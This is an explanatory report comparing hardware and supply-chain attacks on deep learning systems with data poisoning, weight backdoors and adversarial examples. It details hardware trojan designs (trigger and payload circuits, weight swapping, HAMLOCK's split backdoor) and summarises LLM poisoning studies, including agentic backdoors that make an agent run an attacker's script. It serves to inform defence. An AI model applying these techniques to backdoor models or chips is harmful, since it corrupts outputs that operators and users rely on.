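# Hardware and supply-chain threats to deep learning compared with software-level attacks

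## What does a deep learning system rely on when it produces an answer?

A deep learning system is software whose behaviour comes mostly from weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Inference means running the trained model on new inputs. An inference service does this for customers over a network, for example to translate text, read an X-ray or produce a chatbot's reply.

A deep learning system relies on hardware and low-level software as well as on its data and model. Much of the research on attacking such systems deals with the data and the model, such as crafting inputs that a model misreads or planting bad examples in its training set. The model's weights are stored in physical memory, and accelerators, chips built to do a neural network's arithmetic quickly (most commonly GPUs), do the multiplications. Firmware, the low-level software stored on a device, starts and controls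 the accelerators. Many companies supply these parts and the software that connects them, and all the parties and steps involved make up the system's supply chain. Someone who can tamper with one part may be able to change the model's answers, copy its weights or read what customers typed, without touching the training data or the input.

### What the model computes, and where it keeps its numbers

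A neural network is a series of layers. In the simplest networks, each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b and applies a simple non-linear function σ, so that y = σ(Wx + b). The results y, called activations, become the input to the next layer. Language models have more complex layers, but most of their computation is still matrix multiplication.

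The last layer of a language model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. Software converts the logits z into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is therefore about 55 times as likely to come next.

Quantisation means storing a trained model's weights in fewer bits, for instance as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. A common scheme keeps one scale s for a group of weights and an integer q between −128 and 127 for each weight, with w ≈ s × q. If s is 0.01, a weight of 0.4273 becomes the integer 43, which the chip reads back as 0.43. A model with 1.1 billion weights shrinks from about 4.4 gigabytes to 1.1, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

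Those gigabytes sit in DRAM, the main working memory of both computers and GPUs. DRAM holds each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells form grids called banks, and the hardware has to activate a whole row of a bank to read any part of that row. The charge leaks, so the hardware also has to refresh every row many times a second. Because the cells lie so close together, repeatedly activating one row can flip bits in nearby rows, a fault called Rowhammer.

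### One request, from prompt to reply

vLLM is an open-source inference engine that came out of the University of California, Berkeley. It runs on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Intel CPUs, according to PyTorch's *vLLM* page. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, followed a request through its code as it stood in August 2025. His example sends the prompt "The capital of France is" to TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion weights. Suppose that the service runs on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU.

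The prompt first reaches the API server, a web program that vLLM builds from two general-purpose open-source packages, FastAPI and Uvicorn. The server splits the prompt into tokens, attaches settings such as the maximum reply length, and passes the request to the copy of the engine with the shortest queue. It needs the prompt unencrypted to do this. Inside the engine, a scheduler selects which requests run in the next step and reserves GPU memory for the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for tokens it has already processed. Other engines have similar parts. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) divides a typical engine into an API server, a scheduler, a model runner and a decoder. Up to this point, the operator is trusting its own configuration and open-source developers, most of whom it has never met.

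When vLLM starts, before any prompt arrives, it checks that the GPU has enough free memory, builds the model's structure and loads the weights from disk into GPU memory. At this stage the operator relies on whoever published the weights, on the storage system, and on PyTorch, the framework (a library of neural-network building blocks) underneath vLLM. Because vLLM loads the weights once and then keeps using the copy in memory, checking the file on disk does not verify the numbers that the GPU reads a week later. If a model is too large for one GPU, vLLM splits it across several, sometimes in several machines, and the operator also relies on the links between them.

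At each step, the engine copies the token numbers to the GPU and launches kernels, which are small programs compiled for the GPU. These kernels multiply the activations by the weights, layer by layer. vLLM has its own kernels for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Others come from NVIDIA's libraries, and an optional PyTorch compiler can generate more when the engine starts. An accidental or planted flaw in a kernel can produce wrong activations even when the weights are correct.

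The kernels reach the chip through NVIDIA's driver, the software on the host computer that allocates GPU memory and submits work to the GPU. Outsiders can inspect only some of the driver. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA has published the source of the part that runs inside the operating system's kernel, but the part that runs alongside the application and the CUDA runtime remain closed. The public documentation leaves out so much that the researchers had to reconstruct much of the H100's design from patents, instrumented driver code and intercepted calls.

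Firmware is the layer below the driver. Many NVIDIA GPUs contain a GPU System Processor, which handles start-up and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the CPU. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* page, the processor's firmware files come with the driver, and GPUs that support it use it by default. An operator who updates the driver is therefore usually replacing firmware too.

The H100's components start in a fixed order, with signature checks at each stage. Some boards have a separate controller, made by another company, Microchip, that checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor. That processor's built-in start-up code checks the same firmware again. It then checks NVIDIA's signature on the first code that will run on the GPU System Processor, and that code verifies the rest. Gu and colleagues took the overall order from an NVIDIA engineer's post on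 a developer forum, and they could not observe the last handover, from the GPU System Processor to a further security processor, because it happens inside the chip. Code that passes the signature checks was issued by NVIDIA but may still have flaws.

The system also relies on the host computer. In the GPU's ordinary mode, an administrator of the host can freely read and modify the GPU's control registers and memory over PCIe, the link between the host and the GPU. The GPU needs the model and the customer's data unencrypted in its memory to compute, so the administrator can read both the weights and the prompt. The H100 also has a confidential computing mode, which uses isolation and encryption to block the host's access, and it offers attestation, a signed statement from the device about its identity and loaded firmware.

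After the last layer, the engine computes the logits for the next token and samples a token from them. If the customer has asked for output in a fixed format, a third-party library may first set the logits of all forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so code outside the model can control which tokens it can output. The engine repeats the whole pass for each new token, reading the weights from memory again, until it reaches a length limit or a stop marker. It then turns the tokens back into text, and the API server returns the reply. The customer cannot tell from the text which weights, kernels or chip produced it.

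### The hardware chain

No single company designs all the circuits in a GPU. Chip designers license finished circuit blocks, called IP cores, and use design software from other vendors. *SENTAUR* (2024), a paper on finding malicious circuitry, attributes this to limited resources and pressure to reach the market quickly. NVIDIA says in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that it also licenses technology from third parties.

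The design team combines the licensed blocks with its own and produces a layout file, which specifies the shape of the transistors and the wiring between them. Most design houses no longer run a state-of-the-art factory, so they send this file to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) identifies three possible attackers at this stage: a compromised foundry, a single rogue process engineer, or someone who intercepts the file in transit. Any of them could add or swap logic cells in ways that are hard to detect once the chip is made. A malicious change to a chip's circuitry is called a hardware trojan.

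TSMC and Samsung make NVIDIA's wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply its memory. For a data-centre GPU such as the H100, packaging then mounts the processor and stacks of DRAM side by side in one sealed unit, so the memory that holds the weights can come from a different manufacturer than the processor that multiplies them. Contractors including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the finished products. These names come from NVIDIA's own report, which describes the supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia and expanding in the United States and Latin America.

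Somebody also has to install the board's first firmware, and others will replace it later. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to circuitry as most plausible during design and manufacture, and changes to firmware as most plausible during programming, repair and refurbishment. Technicians at those later stages have good reasons to reprogram devices, so one more rewrite attracts no notice. The paper is about microcontrollers rather than GPUs, but the distinction seems to carry over, and the Microchip part on some H100 boards is itself a small controller.

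More parties handle the boards during distribution, including partners, distributors and occasionally a government. For example, under a licence that the United States granted in February 2026, the H200 chips that NVIDIA may sell to certain customers in China must go through an inspection in the United States before they ship. At installation, technicians fit the boards into servers, connect them to a host and set up the software, and they later replace parts that fail. Thummala and colleagues observe that component suppliers, board makers and integrators each control a different part of this path and that none of them sees all of it. The cloud company at the end doesn't see all of it either, and its customers see even less.

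### The software chain

The software chain starts with data. Collecting and labelling enough of it is expensive, so most organisations use public or commercial datasets that somebody else assembled, as Smith and Ingram (2025) point out in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*.

Many operators skip training and download pretrained weights. In Gordic's example, a single line of code names TinyLlama, and vLLM by default fetches the files from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Before the weights reach the operator's disk, someone may also have converted them to another file format or quantised them, which makes them different from the weights the developer tested. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, count each such conversion as a place where errors or malicious changes can enter.

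Packages come next, meaning the framework, the inference engine and their dependencies. An operator who chooses vLLM also gets PyTorch, a web server and many smaller libraries, and probably has not read the code of any of them. Compilers translate source code into the instructions that the CPU or GPU executes. They are easy to forget when reviewing a system, because a reviewer who reads the source code does not see the compiler's output.

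Finally, the operator or a vendor puts most of this into a container image, a file that bundles a program with its libraries so that it runs the same way on any machine. Tools such as Docker build the images, and Kubernetes starts them across a cluster. Anyone who builds on another party's image inherits everything in it. The kernel part of the GPU driver stays outside the image, on the host, which the cloud provider often controls when the machine is rented. An operator can replace a bad package in an afternoon, but removing a bad circuit requires replacing the chip.

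### Faults, attacks and what can go wrong

Hardware can also fail without an attacker. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) uses this to distinguish reliability from security. Manufacturing variation, memory errors and harsh operating conditions can all cause faults that alter a network's behaviour, whereas an attack requires someone who intends the result. The two can look the same in the machine itself, because a failing memory cell and a hostile program can flip the same bit. The distinction still matters for defence, because engineers often design fault protection on the assumption that errors are rare and random, while an attacker can look for the place where an error does the most damage.

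*Security & Privacy*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, defines security by three properties that attackers can violate. Integrity means that the weights, code and outputs are what their owner intended. An attacker can violate it by altering a kernel so that the model misclassifies certain images. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot learn the weights or the customers' prompts. Availability means that the service works when people need it, and an attacker can undermine it by crashing the GPU or just slowing it down.

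A system can keep one of these properties and lose another. The H100's confidential computing mode is designed to protect confidentiality and integrity but not availability, since whoever controls the host can always refuse to run the job. A chip that secretly leaked a model's weights while computing every answer correctly would break only confidentiality, and tests of the model's accuracy alone would not detect the leak.

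## How do hardware and supply-chain attacks differ from attacks on data and models?

Security researchers usually write a trained network as a function of its input, f_w(x), where x is the input and w the weights. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, use this notation (with θ for the weights) and add the training data D, from which a training algorithm finds the weights that fit the examples best. The chip does not appear in the formula, because it should compute f and do nothing else. Comparing hardware attacks with the others requires a term for it:

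y = F(x, w_H, H), where w = train(D)

H is the hardware that executes the model, and w_H is the copy of the weights w that the hardware holds. In an uncompromised system, w_H equals w and H does the arithmetic correctly, so the output is f_w(x). Data poisoning changes the training data D and, through training, w. A weight backdoor changes w directly, and an adversarial example changes only the input x. A hardware attack changes H, or changes w_H while leaving the weight file on disk unchanged.

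### One score, reversed four ways

A toy road-sign reader has two inputs, x, and two weights, w, and reports "stop" when the score w·x is above zero. With w = (0.5, −0.25) and x = (2, 2), the score is 0.5. To make the system miss the stop sign, an attacker has to lower the score to zero or below, and can do so in at least four ways.

| Change | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 | 0.5 |
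| The input becomes (2, 4.1) | 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 4.1 | −0.025 |
| Retraining produces the weights (0.5, −0.6) | 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 | −0.2 |
| One sign bit flips in memory, so 0.5 becomes −0.5 | −0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 | −1.5 |
| A circuit reverses the sign of the finished sum | −(0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2) | −0.5 |

Suppose the operator runs three common checks. A file hash is a short fingerprint of the model file that changes if anyone edits it. A backdoor scan searches the weights, or the model's answers to many test inputs, for signs of a hidden trigger. An input filter checks for unusual inputs before the model processes them.

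Only the input filter might detect the altered input, because a value of 4.1 may stand out if most values are near 2. The hash and the scan find nothing because the model itself is intact.

A hash check catches the retrained weights only if the attacker swapped the file after the publisher computed the hash. If the attacker poisoned the training data instead, the publisher unknowingly hashed the bad weights and the check passes. A scan might still find the problem. The original weights give "stop" whenever the second input is less than twice the first, while the retrained weights require it to be less than about 0.83 times the first, so tests with signs between those limits would show the error. A real backdoor is much narrower and affects only inputs with the trigger. The input filter finds nothing because (2, 2) is an ordinary input.

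None of the three checks detects the flipped bit, because the file still holds 0.5. The attack is crude, though, and a simple accuracy test on the running system would expose it. With the weights (−0.5, −0.25), every pair of positive inputs gives a negative score, so the system never reports a stop sign.

The circuit also gets past all three. An operator who read the weights back from memory would find the flipped bit but not the circuit, which leaves the stored weights and the input intact. If the circuit acts only when a rare pattern arrives, an accuracy test on the running chip would also miss it unless the test happened to include that pattern. The input filter helps somewhat in this case, since the pattern has to arrive through x and may look odd.

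### Why checks on the model assume trustworthy hardware

Testers normally scan a model on a machine they trust, so the result describes F(x, w, H) for their own hardware, H. It applies to the deployed system only if the deployed chip holds the same weights and does the same arithmetic.

Warnecke and colleagues built a hardware trojan into an accelerator that replaces 30 weights, 0.069% of the model, as the weights stream into the chip. A traffic-sign model then classifies a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when a trigger patch is present. The model outside the chip never changes, so it passes cryptographic checks, and its file contains no backdoor for a scan to find. They say that all existing defences against backdoors rely on a trusted accelerator. That seems right for defences that inspect the weights or recompute the activations elsewhere. It is too strong for a test that runs inputs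 through the deployed chip and checks the outputs, although such a test still needs an input that contains the trigger.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker slightly alters the model's weights so that up to three neurons produce unusually high activations when the trigger is in the image. The model on its own still classifies that image correctly. A small circuit on the chip monitors those neurons and changes the final scores when they fire. On three standard image sets (handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs), the attack worked on every triggered image. Scanning the model for wrong answers doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the wrong answers appear only when the model runs on the altered chip.

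A hash would reveal HAMLOCK's changes to the weights if the owner had trained the model and could read it back from the finished device. Amgain and colleagues consider this practically impossible on the hardware they study, which consists of purpose-built chips for small devices that load weights at runtime or have them built in. They exclude commercial GPUs, so their result does not transfer directly to a data-centre service.

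### Comparing the classes

Researchers have drawn the boundary in different places. *A System-level Perspective to Understand the Vulnerability of Deep Learning Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "algorithmic" attacks, which cause wrong predictions through altered inputs or poisoned data, from "system-level" attacks on the components of a machine learning system. The system-level category nominally includes hardware, but none of the paper's three worked cases alters a chip. One hides private training data in the weights, another hides malware there, and the third uses a network to generate the key that unlocks malware.

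Shafique and colleagues sorted threats by the point where the attacker inserts them. In their scheme, only the hardware trojan enters at hardware design. They list its countermeasures, checking that a circuit is equivalent to its specification and measuring side channels, for no other threat. For backdoors, they list pruning and fine-tuning, which change the model.

NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, lists six capabilities an attacker might have in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: control of the training data, the model, the test inputs or the source code, limited control over labels, and the ability to send queries. The list does not include control of hardware, and NIST leaves attacks on the platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

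| | Data poisoning | Weight backdoor | Adversarial example | Bit flip in memory | Hardware trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | D, and so w | w in the model file | x | w_H | H |
| Access needed | A way to get examples or labels into the training set | Write access to the file, or a place where others download it | A way to submit or alter inputs | A program on the same machine, or physical access | A role in chip design or manufacture, and for some trojans later access to the device |
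| Time of insertion | Before or during training | During or after training | During inference | While the model is in memory | Before the chip ships |
| Systems reached | Every model trained on the data | Every system that loads the file | Systems that receive the input | Usually one machine | Potentially every chip with the altered design |
| After retraining | Gone after a fresh start on clean data; may survive clean fine-tuning | Same as for poisoning | Attacker may need a new input | Gone once the machine reloads the weights | Circuit remains, but may need new instructions |
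| Visibility to model-level checks | Scan may find it; hash passes | Scan may find it; hash fails if the owner has a clean reference | None in the model; an input filter may find it | None in the file | None in the file, except where the attack also alters weights |
| Repair | Clean the data and retrain | Restore a clean file | Filter inputs or train for robustness | Reload the weights and close the route | Replace the chip |

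Retraining a model does not remove a hardware trojan, but may make the trojan ineffective. The circuit in *Evil from Within* swaps particular weights of a particular model and stays dormant for any other, so thorough retraining could disable it until the attacker loads a new set of replacements. The owner would have no way of knowing that this had happened.

### How much data does a poisoner need?

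*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the amount of poisoned data an attack needs should be measured as a percentage of the training data. Researchers had used that measure for years, and it makes large models look fairly safe, since even 0.1% of a huge text collection is a lot of text to plant. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in October 2025.

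The team trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including three repeats of each setup and extra runs with half and double the data for the two smaller sizes. They measured success by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as working if perplexity rose by more than 50.

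The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

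Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, however, and the team did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the training set, not reaching an exact number of documents, because someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

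A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent that operates a computer's command line produces a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. Each model went through clean post-training before the test. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in any of five runs. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request as the trigger, a 4-billion-weight model produced the command about 51% of the time on a single attempt, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, the 32-attempt figure fell to 10.5%.

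By their own document counts, 0.1% is roughly half a million documents. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since the number needed could still be constant for a given behaviour. But any such constant for hijacking an agent is probably far above 250, so 250 should not be treated as the number needed for poisoning in general.

The evidence on persistence is mixed too. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor through clean post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a milder effect, a planted preference for one named entity over another. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of that effect in a model with 65 million weights and under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on pairs of preferred and rejected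 answers switched off a backdoor that poisoned fine-tuning had planted. The experiments differ in the planted behaviour, model size and training stage, so it is hard to say which result a developer should expect.

A data attack can cost very little. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, repeats an earlier estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public image dataset, would cost about $60. Altering a chip's circuitry, by contrast, requires access to its design or manufacturing process, which very few people have.

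### Where supply-chain attacks fit

The comparison has no column for supply-chain attacks because the term describes how the attacker got in. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, includes *AI Supply Chain Compromise* in its catalogue of attack techniques as a way to gain initial access to a system. The entry lists hardware, data and its labels, the software stack and the model itself as possible entry points.

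An attacker can therefore use the same route to change D, w or H. According to MITRE's *Data*, an attacker could alter labels through an outside labelling service, which is a data attack. A supplier of pretrained weights could plant a backdoor in the file, and NIST names suppliers as one source of such model poisoning. A vendor of circuit blocks could deliver a block containing a trojan. Tampered software is harder to place in the formula because a bad GPU kernel has the same effect as an altered chip, but an update can remove it.

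Hardware attacks also don't always come through the supply chain. A co-tenant, another customer whose program runs on the same machine, could use Rowhammer to flip bits on hardware that every supplier built honestly. Some attacks need more than one route. In *Evil from Within*, the attacker first gets the circuit into the chip through a designer, supplier or factory, and later needs access to the finished device, for example in a car workshop, to load the replacement weights. An investigator who knows only that an attack came through the supply chain knows where the attacker entered but little about what to repair.

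### Are hardware attacks really a separate class?

Many hardware and supply-chain attacks arguably do not differ from attacks on the model. One test is whether someone with write access to the model file could have produced the same wrong answers. By this test, both toy hardware attacks are equivalent to attacks on the weights. An attacker could reproduce the effect of the flipped bit by saving the weights as (−0.5, −0.25). They could also reproduce the effect of the circuit that reverses the sum, since the weights (−0.5, 0.25) give the same score of −0.5 and match the circuit on every other input.

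To create a hardware trojan, Warnecke and colleagues build an ordinary backdoored model in software, compare it with the original, and load only the weights that differ into the chip. The altered chip then computes the same results as the backdoored model. So much of what researchers know about backdoors in models should also apply to this kind of hardware trojan, including how small a change can be and which triggers work.

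But editing the model's file cannot reproduce some hardware attacks. When the weights are fixed, the output depends only on the input, whereas a circuit can also keep count or wait. Amgain and colleagues describe trojans that stay dormant through all testing and act only after months of operation. No edit to the toy model's two weights could do that, because neither input carries the date. And when a chip only leaks secrets, the output y does not change, so there is no wrong answer for a file edit to reproduce.

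Separating hardware and supply-chain attacks from attacks on data and models is most useful for defence. NIST reasonably leaves the platform out of its taxonomy of attacks on learning, and its category of model poisoning describes the effect of the traffic-sign trojan well enough. But that category would mislead an operator trying to repair the system. An operator who blamed the misread stop sign on a poisoned model would scan the file, find nothing, reinstall a clean copy, and get the same wrong answer the next time the trigger appeared.

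## What can an altered chip do to a model?

The first accuracy test would expose a circuit like the one in the toy road-sign reader, which reversed the sign of every score. To get past testing, an attacker needs a circuit that acts only under a chosen condition that ordinary inputs don't meet. Hardware trojans therefore usually have a trigger circuit, which checks for the condition, and a payload circuit, which changes the chip's behaviour when the condition holds.

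### Triggers and payloads

Let s be the correct value at some point in the chip and s′ the value the attacker wants there. The trigger circuit outputs t, which is normally 0 and becomes 1 when the condition holds. The altered chip then passes on

s_out = (1 − t)·s + t·s′

A multiplexer, a switch that selects one of two signals, is enough to do this. While t is 0, the chip gives the same answers as a clean one.

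The simplest trigger circuits compare a few bits with a stored pattern. If all patterns of k bits were equally likely, one would fire by accident about once in 2ᵏ inputs. Amgain and colleagues describe an earlier trojan that checks 72 bits from a small window of the image. Since 2⁷² is about 5 × 10²¹, that is far more images than anyone can test. Pixels in real images are not random, so the actual odds depend on how unusual the chosen pattern is.

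An attacker can also combine conditions. Amgain and colleagues tested a trigger that needed one small patch in each bottom corner of the image. It worked every time with both patches and never with only one. Other triggers track earlier inputs. For example, a counter can fire after a set number of inferences, and a slightly larger circuit can fire after several patterns appear in a fixed order.

The payload can go almost anywhere that numbers pass through the chip. It could replace weights on their way in, activations between layers, or logits at the end. A change in an early layer may fade before it reaches the output, while a change to the logits affects the output directly. The amount an attacker must know about the model when the chip is made depends on the design, and researchers have steadily reduced it since 2018.

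### A trojan for one network and one image

In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Clements and Lao believed they were the first to study trojans aimed at neural networks. Warnecke and colleagues credit the idea to both them and the team behind an attack called Hu-Fu. In Hu-Fu, the attacker trains a network so that activating a subset of its weights produces a wrong answer, and then activates that subset through a physical wire.

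Clements and Lao assume that a company trains a network, wires its weights permanently into a chip design for speed, and sends the design to a foundry. The foundry could then read the network's structure and every weight, but would not have the training or test data. A supplier of licensed circuit blocks might also insert a trojan, and a government might press a foundry or designer to alter products for export. They suggest, for example, that someone who profits from selling a drug might alter a diagnostic device to misdiagnose selected patients.

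The attacker first picks one image to serve as the trigger and one layer to hold the trojan. Running the image through the network gives the activations that enter that layer, and the trigger circuit detects those values. The attacker then needs a small set of neurons in the layer whose outputs, if changed, would change the final answer. To find them, Clements and Lao adapted a method for making adversarial examples that ranks pixels by how strongly they affect the output. Their version ranks neurons, changes the top one, and repeats until the answer changes. The result is much like an adversarial example created inside the network, but the input image is unchanged.

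The attack was tested on two seven-layer networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs. It worked in 95% to 100% of attempts, depending on the layer and the setting, and changed no predictions on the ordinary test images.

Their best-known figure is that altering 0.03% of the neurons in one layer, or about two of 5,880, was enough to cause a wrong answer. This was in the fifth layer of the digit network, with an ordinary-looking trigger image and an attacker who would accept any wrong answer. Forcing a particular wrong answer took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. Attacks on layers closer to the output had to alter a larger percentage of the neurons, but fewer neurons in total because those layers are smaller. Forcing a particular wrong answer took about 28 neurons in the first layer and about two in the last.

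The network's activation function also affected how many neurons the attack had to alter. With random images as triggers, the attack had to alter about five neurons in the fifth layer if activations could grow without limit, but about 89 if the function kept them between −1 and 1, because each neuron then had less effect.

All of these figures are counts of neurons, from which little can be inferred about the size of the circuit. Clements and Lao simulated the attack in software and only sketched the circuits, so they did not measure area or power. Each trojan also responds only to one chosen image or a very similar one, so it could not make a car misread every stop sign with a certain sticker. Amgain and colleagues argue that making the attack work on many different images would take much more circuitry, because the same patch produces different activations against different backgrounds.

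The assumption about wired-in weights is probably the biggest restriction. Many accelerators, including Google's TPU, run whatever model their owner loads, and that model often does not exist yet when the factory makes the chip.

### Loading the backdoor after the chip ships

Warnecke and colleagues address this problem in work that first appeared in 2023. They separate the circuit, which must be inserted during design or manufacture, from the backdoor, which the attacker can design after seeing the model. The attack has four stages: inserting the circuit, designing the backdoor, loading it, and running the model.

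In the insertion stage, the attacker adds a general mechanism for swapping weights. The accelerator cannot hold a whole network at once, so the host processor sends it the weights in pieces. The trojan sits where the chip copies these pieces from shared memory into its own buffer. Nothing indicates which model or layer a piece belongs to, so the trojan compares the memory address of each transfer with a short list. When an address matches, a multiplexer substitutes weights from a small memory inside the trojan. The list and that memory contain nothing useful when the chip leaves the factory, so the trojan has no effect yet.

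The attacker designs the backdoor after someone has deployed the chip. This requires a copy of the model, which the attacker might extract from a device, but not the training data. Warnecke and colleagues used 30 photographs of stop signs that they took in their own city. Because the trojan has little memory, they looked for a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to f_{w+δ}(x) = "stop" and f_{w+δ}(x + T) = "right of way"

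Here δ is the change to the weights, ‖δ‖₀ is the number of weights that change, x is an image of a stop sign, and T is the trigger patch. Checking every combination of weights is impossible. Ordinary training cannot minimise the count directly, because training makes small adjustments and a count changes in whole steps. A common substitute is to train the backdoor as usual but add a penalty, λ‖δ‖₁, where ‖δ‖₁ is the total size of the changes. The penalty pushes most of them to zero or close to it, and a larger λ makes the backdoor smaller but less reliable.

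The researchers reduced the number of changed weights further in two steps. They first trained only the last layer, concentrating on the neuron that the patch could influence most. They then sorted the changes by size and kept only as many of the largest as the backdoor needed to work on 90% of triggered images. With a patch covering 2.25% of the image, the attack changed 80 weights, compared with 1,092 for an earlier method. With a patch covering 6.25%, it changed seven. A face-recognition network with more than 10 million weights in its last layer needed only five changes.

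Penalising the number of changed weights directly produced even smaller backdoors, with just two changed weights for the larger patch. Quantisation made these useless to the attacker because one large weight can change the scale for its whole group. For example, if the largest weight in a group is 1.27, the scale is 0.01 and a weight of 0.43 is stored as the integer 43. If the backdoor raises a single weight to 5.08, the scale grows to 0.04 and the unchanged 0.43 is stored as 11. In the experiment, the two large changes altered almost all of the roughly 43,700 stored numbers in the last layer, far too many for the trojan's memory. The seven smaller changes did not affect the other stored numbers.

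To load the backdoor, the attacker converts the new weights to the chip's number format and writes them into the trojan's memory. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that an over-the-air update could do this without a workshop visit. One group could put the circuit into every car of a certain model and load the backdoor into only a few. Nobody involved in one stage needs detailed knowledge of the others.

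The last stage is ordinary use, with the trojan swapping the weights as they arrive.

### The test on a Xilinx accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues built the trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, now part of AMD, and ran the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuitry can be reconfigured after manufacture. Xilinx publishes the design encrypted, but the encryption standard has known weaknesses, and the team thinks an attacker could decrypt, alter and re-encrypt such a design.

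Seven changes had been enough before quantisation but were not enough on the chip, so the team tried up to 100. The success rate levelled off at about 83% after 40 changes. They settled on 30, which made the system misread 78.15% of the stop signs that carried the patch. The patch measured 50 by 50 pixels and covered 6.25% of the 200 by 200 pixel image. This version of the trojan added 0.24% to the accelerator's circuitry and no clock cycles.

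Accuracy on ordinary inputs was about 94% with or without the backdoor. Quantisation had already lowered it from 97.43% to 94.49%, so a small loss would not look suspicious. The replacement weights also kept working fairly well after the team trained the original model further on 4,400 images, as a software update might.

The published share of 0.069% for these 30 weights is correct only if the total counts just the last layer, which has roughly 43,700 weights. The whole network has millions, so the true share is much smaller, which makes the result slightly more impressive.

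More than a fifth of the triggered signs were still read correctly, though, and the experiment simplified the loading stage. The team used an FPGA and loaded the new weights by updating the chip's configuration instead of building a hidden programming interface. A chip with fixed circuitry would need that interface, and the attacker would have to reach it in a deployed device. Warnecke and colleagues say the attack carries over easily to fixed chips, noting that Google's TPU has a similar architecture. That is plausible for the swapping circuit, but they did not test it. Shuffling the order in which weights go to the chip would not reveal the trojan, but they mention it as a fairly low-overhead way for an operator to keep the trojan from finding the right weights.

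### HAMLOCK splits the backdoor

The Xilinx trojan has to store weights and track addresses. HAMLOCK, which Amgain and colleagues published in October 2025, moves most of the work into the model, so the circuit only has to compare a few bits.

The attacker needs a role in making the chip and full access to the model's weights. In one scenario, the customer downloads a model that already contains the attacker's changes and sends it to a malicious manufacturer. In the other, the customer trains a clean model and the manufacturer alters it before building the device.

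A chip that only monitored an ordinary poisoned model would not work well. In the model the team examined, no single neuron clearly separated images with the trigger from images without it, so they created one that did. In the one-neuron version, they set a first-layer neuron's weights to zero everywhere except where the trigger patch goes, so that the rest of the image had no effect on it. They then adjusted the patch or the remaining weights to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible to the patch, and shifted its offset so that its response to clean images stayed below a threshold. The patch in these tests was three by three pixels.

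The threshold test is easy to do in hardware because of how computers store numbers. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that give its rough size as a power of two, and 23 bits for precision. If clean images always leave the chosen neuron at or below zero, the trigger circuit only has to read the sign bit. Otherwise it reads the exponent. An activation of 3 lies between 2¹ and 2², and one of 40 lies between 2⁵ and 2⁶, so the circuit can tell them apart by comparing exponents, without doing arithmetic on the full numbers.

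The payload circuit also uses the exponent. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 6 and the attacker's class has a logit of 1.5. Adding 3 to the exponent of the attacker's logit multiplies the logit by eight, to 12, so the attacker's class wins.

A defender might inspect the first layer neuron by neuron, so the attack also has a three-neuron version. It uses one neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers, and the circuit acts only when all three are unusually active. The attacker calibrates them with about 100 clean images. On one network, calibrating with five images gave 70% success, and 500 gave about 98%.

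| Image set | Accuracy lost on clean images, in percentage points | Success with one neuron | Success with three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
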